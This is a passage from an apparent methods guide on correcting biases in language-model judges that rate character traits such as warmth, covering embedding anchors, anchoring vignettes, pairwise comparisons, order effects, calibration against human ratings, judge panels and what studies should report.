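Descriptions that work for one trait may fail for another. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested this with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The method compares a survey answer with five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, then averages the five points, giving the most weight to those whose statements are most similar to the answer.

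The first anchors used formal language, such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor." Vera Pichardo then rewrote them as things a customer might say. The anchor for the lowest score now began, "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time." In a pilot with 17 answers, exact matches with human-assigned scores rose from 9 to 14, an increase of 29 percentage points. The formal statements had been too similar for the method to tell them apart.

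A larger test with 69 answers gave very uneven results:

| Subject of the answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Intention to buy | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Ease of use | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Trust | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Importance | 3 of 9 (33%) |

These percentages are rough because there are so few answers per subject. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 100%. Poor anchors are a plausible explanation for the low figure on importance but not for the one on ease, because a second embedding model using the same anchors matched every answer about ease but still only a third of those about importance.

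It isn't clear how far this applies to chat models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the same 69 answers directly using generic labels, Claude matched 87% of the scores and GPT-4o matched 83%. With labels written for each subject, Claude stayed at 87% and GPT-4o fell to 80%. But those labels were short phrases such as "very satisfied", not descriptions of behavior, and the answers stated the writer's opinion fairly openly. Inferring warmth from a refusal at a library desk is harder, so better descriptions might help more there.

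The embedding method could also help check a trait judge, because an embedding model doesn't answer as an assistant and its scores depend on how similar a text is to the anchors. It was less accurate than the chat models, so it would be more useful for showing that a judge's average has shifted than for scoring individual replies.

The number of points on the scale and the wording of the prompt also affect the ratings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, to language models. In pilot tests the models could not reliably spread probabilities over ten answer options, so the researchers merged the options into fewer. Some answers also changed with the capitalization of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". The study therefore used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question and pooled the results. Anyone using a model to judge traits can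 do the same with the rating prompt. Averaging over paraphrases reduces the effect of wording, but it does not remove a neutral point that is the same in all of them.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short fixed description that every rater scores on the same scale as the real targets. King and colleagues developed the method for surveys. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

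The respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, at one end, supported a candidate who was about to win an election and had promised to fix the problem. Moses, at the other, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's. When King and colleagues rescored each person's answer by its position among that person's vignette ratings, Mexico scored higher than China.

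The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for the real question. Vignette equivalence means that all raters perceive the same level of the trait in each vignette, apart from random error. Raters may still give that level different numbers, which is the difference the method is meant to correct.

To apply this to a trait judge, a researcher could write three replies from librarians who have to refuse a renewal, then have both people and the judge rate the replies for warmth. The scores here are invented.

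| Reply | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cold vignette: "Someone else wants it. You've had it long enough." | 27 | 5 |
| Average vignette: "Sorry, that one's reserved. It's due back today." | 50 | 28 |
| Warm vignette: "What a shame, you were nearly done! I'll put you next in line." | 77 | 55 |
| Target | Not rated | 12 |

The judge gave the target 12, the cold vignette 5 and the average vignette 28, so it rated the target between cold and average, although a score of 12 on its own looks like extreme coldness. King and colleagues' simplest correction records only this position. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions, from "below cold" to "above warm", and the target is in the third.

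If the judge's scores are roughly evenly spaced, a formula gives a more precise answer:

**position = (target − lower vignette) ÷ (upper vignette − lower vignette)**

The target is (12 − 5) ÷ (28 − 5) ≈ 0.30, or 30%, of the way from the cold vignette to the average one. People scored those vignettes 27 and 50, which puts the target at 27 + 0.30 × 23 ≈ 34. The character is somewhat cool, about as warm as the blunt librarian in the earlier examples.

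The correction works whether the missing 22 points come from anchoring or severity. It also works if the judge compresses the scale, because the formula adjusts the gaps between vignettes as well as their level.

Response consistency is probably easier to achieve here than in a survey, because the judge rates other speakers in both the vignettes and the targets, never itself. It could still fail if the vignettes are one-line summaries and the targets are long transcripts. The vignettes should match the targets in format, setting and length, and the judge should score them in separate conversations with the same prompt. Vignette equivalence would fail if one judge read "What a shame" as sympathy and another read it as sarcasm. An early warning sign is that a judge ranks the vignettes in a different order than people do.

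One vignette per level is too few, because if the judge rates that vignette oddly, repeating the rating won't help. Four or five different vignettes at each level would average out such oddities. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* develops methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes in human surveys.

Vignettes can't separate characters that the judge scored 0. Rewriting the scale so its lowest point describes something more extreme may separate them, but the judge then has to rate everything again.

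They also can't correct ratings of strangeness, which have no direction. It is better to correct the ratings of warmth, caution and other directional traits first, then calculate strangeness as the distance from the human average.

Support for vignettes comes mainly from human surveys, and even there it is incomplete. King and colleagues had no exact measure of political influence to compare with their corrected scores. Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) considered it unclear whether health vignettes worked as intended and strictly tested the assumptions behind some of the most widely used ones. A researcher who adopts the method for a trait judge should also check some corrected scores against people's ratings.

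### Comparing targets in pairs

A researcher who only needs to compare characters can avoid the numerical scale. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) introduce a toolkit in which a judge sees two replies to the same prompt and says which has more of a trait, such as a friendly tone. They gave 500 prompts to models from three companies and compared each reply with one from GPT-4o.

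Their main measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the judge compares 100 pairs of replies for friendliness. It picks the target's reply in 60 and GPT-4o's in 20, and makes no choice in the other 20. The target wins 75% of the 80 pairs with a choice. Rescaling this so that chance is 0 and a perfect record is 1 gives (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying by 0.8, the share of pairs with a choice, gives a strength of 0.4.

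When a judge compares two replies, a bias that shifts both ratings equally cancels out. However, every result is relative to the comparison model. A friendliness of 0 means "as friendly as GPT-4o", so the neutral point is again an assistant, though now it is stated. Using replies that ordinary people wrote to the same prompts instead of GPT-4o's would give a human reference.

Pairwise comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference. Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, one public and one that Meta had entered in a chatbot ranking. The ranking version had a strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm, so it sounded more enthusiastic in nearly every pair. That figure doesn't show whether it was slightly or much more enthusiastic each time.

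Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits to check the judges. When a judge and the researchers both marked a trait as relevant, the best judges chose the same reply as the researchers about 95% of the time. Relevance itself was harder to settle, and for politeness even the two researchers agreed on it barely more often than chance. Relevance directly affects strength, so a judge that rarely detects small differences in politeness will produce weaker results than one that detects them all. Self-preference can also persist when judges compare pairs. The toolkit's Gemini judge showed some family-specific bias, though Findeis and colleagues considered it too small to change their main results.

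### Keeping earlier items from becoming the standard

Rating many replies in one prompt saves money, but the first few can become the standard for the rest. For example, the model may rate a polite librarian as cold after seeing five gushing ones.

Search evaluation has a similar effect, called threshold priming, in which raters score a passage higher after a run of poor ones and lower after a run of good ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persona prompt could reduce it in three older models. Each batch ended with the same four or eight passages but began with either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. They measured priming as the difference in the shared passages' average score between the two kinds of batch.

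A persona low in neuroticism reduced the effect in six of the eight versions of the experiment for all three models. The results for other personas depended heavily on the model. Telling the judge to be highly agreeable reduced the effect in all eight versions for both Llama 3 models but in none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any persona made the scores more accurate, and a new persona could move the neutral point, so using one is risky if anchoring is the concern.

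Giving each target its own conversation is safer. If that costs too much, the researcher can shuffle the targets, rate them in several different orders, and average the results. Shuffling spreads the effect evenly across targets but doesn't remove it. If nine-tenths of the targets are warm assistants, most batches will still set a warm standard.

The same caution applies to scored examples, which people often add to a prompt to show the judge what they want. These examples can help set the middle of the scale if people scored them, but if another chat model did, they pass on that model's neutral point.

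### Calibrating on people's ratings

Every method so far relies on people, either to find the average reply or to score the vignettes. The most direct way to reduce the bias is to have people rate a sample of the actual targets, then use those ratings to correct the judge.

The calibration sample has to include blunt, cold and eccentric texts. Suppose a researcher calibrates on polite assistants alone and finds that the judge scores them 22 points too low. Adding 22 points corrects those scores, but it also raises every character the judge scored 0 to 22, even if people would put one at 20 and another at 5. The researcher couldn't detect this error from the calibration data.

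A workable sample might have 250 texts, with 50 each from ordinary people, assistants, blunt characters, cold characters and eccentric characters. If the gap between the judge's score and the average human rating has a standard deviation of 12 points across texts, 50 texts give each group's average gap a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 10-point shift and to check whether it is the same for each group. If the judge scores assistants 22 points too low but eccentrics 35 points too low, a single correction won't work for both.

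Each trait needs its own calibration. The researcher should test each correction on characters that weren't used to make it, because a correction that fits the original characters can fail on new ones.

Human ratings can be biased too. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that numerical and textual anchors significantly changed people's ratings of chatbot dialogue, and that the effect was stronger when people rated two qualities on one screen. Raters should therefore see one trait at a time and never see the judge's score. They should also come from the population named in the prompt. If the prompt names British adults, for example, five colleagues from an AI company would be a poor sample, and they may have grown used to the way assistants talk.

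This is the most expensive remedy, but it needn't be repeated in full every month. Once people have rated the vignettes, the researcher can rerun them through the judge whenever its developer releases an update, and collect more human ratings if the judge's scores have changed.

### Adding judges, or reweighting one

A panel of models may cost less than human raters, but models trained on overlapping data can share a bias that comparing them with each other can't detect. Gara's nine models came from eight laboratories in two countries and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Because of the possible shared bias, Gara calls this agreement reliability, not validity.

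Vera Pichardo's data contain an error of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each meant to express a given score from 1 to 5. Claude and GPT-4o then rated the answers and gave identical scores to 86% of them. Claude's ratings averaged 0.23 points below the intended score and GPT-4o's averaged 0.15 below, while the embedding method's averaged 0.08 above. Claude's largest average error, 0.66 points, was on answers meant to be mildly negative. Claude may have written those answers more harshly than intended, so the error isn't clear evidence of a rating bias. If it is a rating bias, a panel of these two judges would not have exposed it.

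A panel of similar assistants would also keep any shift they share through persona anchoring. If three fully anchored judges had an average J of +1.5 for warmth, adding a cold judge at −1.5 would lower the average to +0.75 and halve the shift. Canceling it completely would take judges whose levels average zero, and finding them would require the human ratings the panel was supposed to replace. A panel still helps reduce errors that differ between judges and find replies that need a human reader.

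Reweighting corrects a different fault, which is how much each attribute counts towards a judge's preference. Cao and colleagues predict which of two replies a judge will prefer from a weighted sum of the judge's 87 attribute judgments. To match an outside standard, they keep those judgments fixed and learn new weights from reference choices. This raised average agreement with the reference choices from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One of the 17 datasets was unusually easy to predict, and without it the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. On three datasets where they varied the number of labelled pairs, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 pairs.

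This can stop a judge from rewarding warmth too much when it chooses the better reply, and it takes few resources. It can't correct a warmth score, because it doesn't change how the judge assesses warmth. The formula's constant represents a general lean towards one of the two reply positions, not the middle of a warmth scale. The new weights are also only as good as the reference choices, some of which came from AI models or benchmark rules instead of people.

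### What to report

Readers can judge a personality score for themselves if the report gives:

- the judge's exact model name and version, the dates of the ratings, and the settings, including whether the model reasoned before answering;
- the full prompt, with every scale description and example, and whether the judge rated targets singly, in pairs or in batches;
- the reference population that the middle of the scale stands for, or the comparison model if the ratings are relative;
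- the text of the vignettes, with the scores that people and the judge gave them;
- the number and type of texts that people also rated, who those people were, and the judge's average signed error for each trait and type of character;
- the share of scores at each end of the scale, separately for each trait and type of character.
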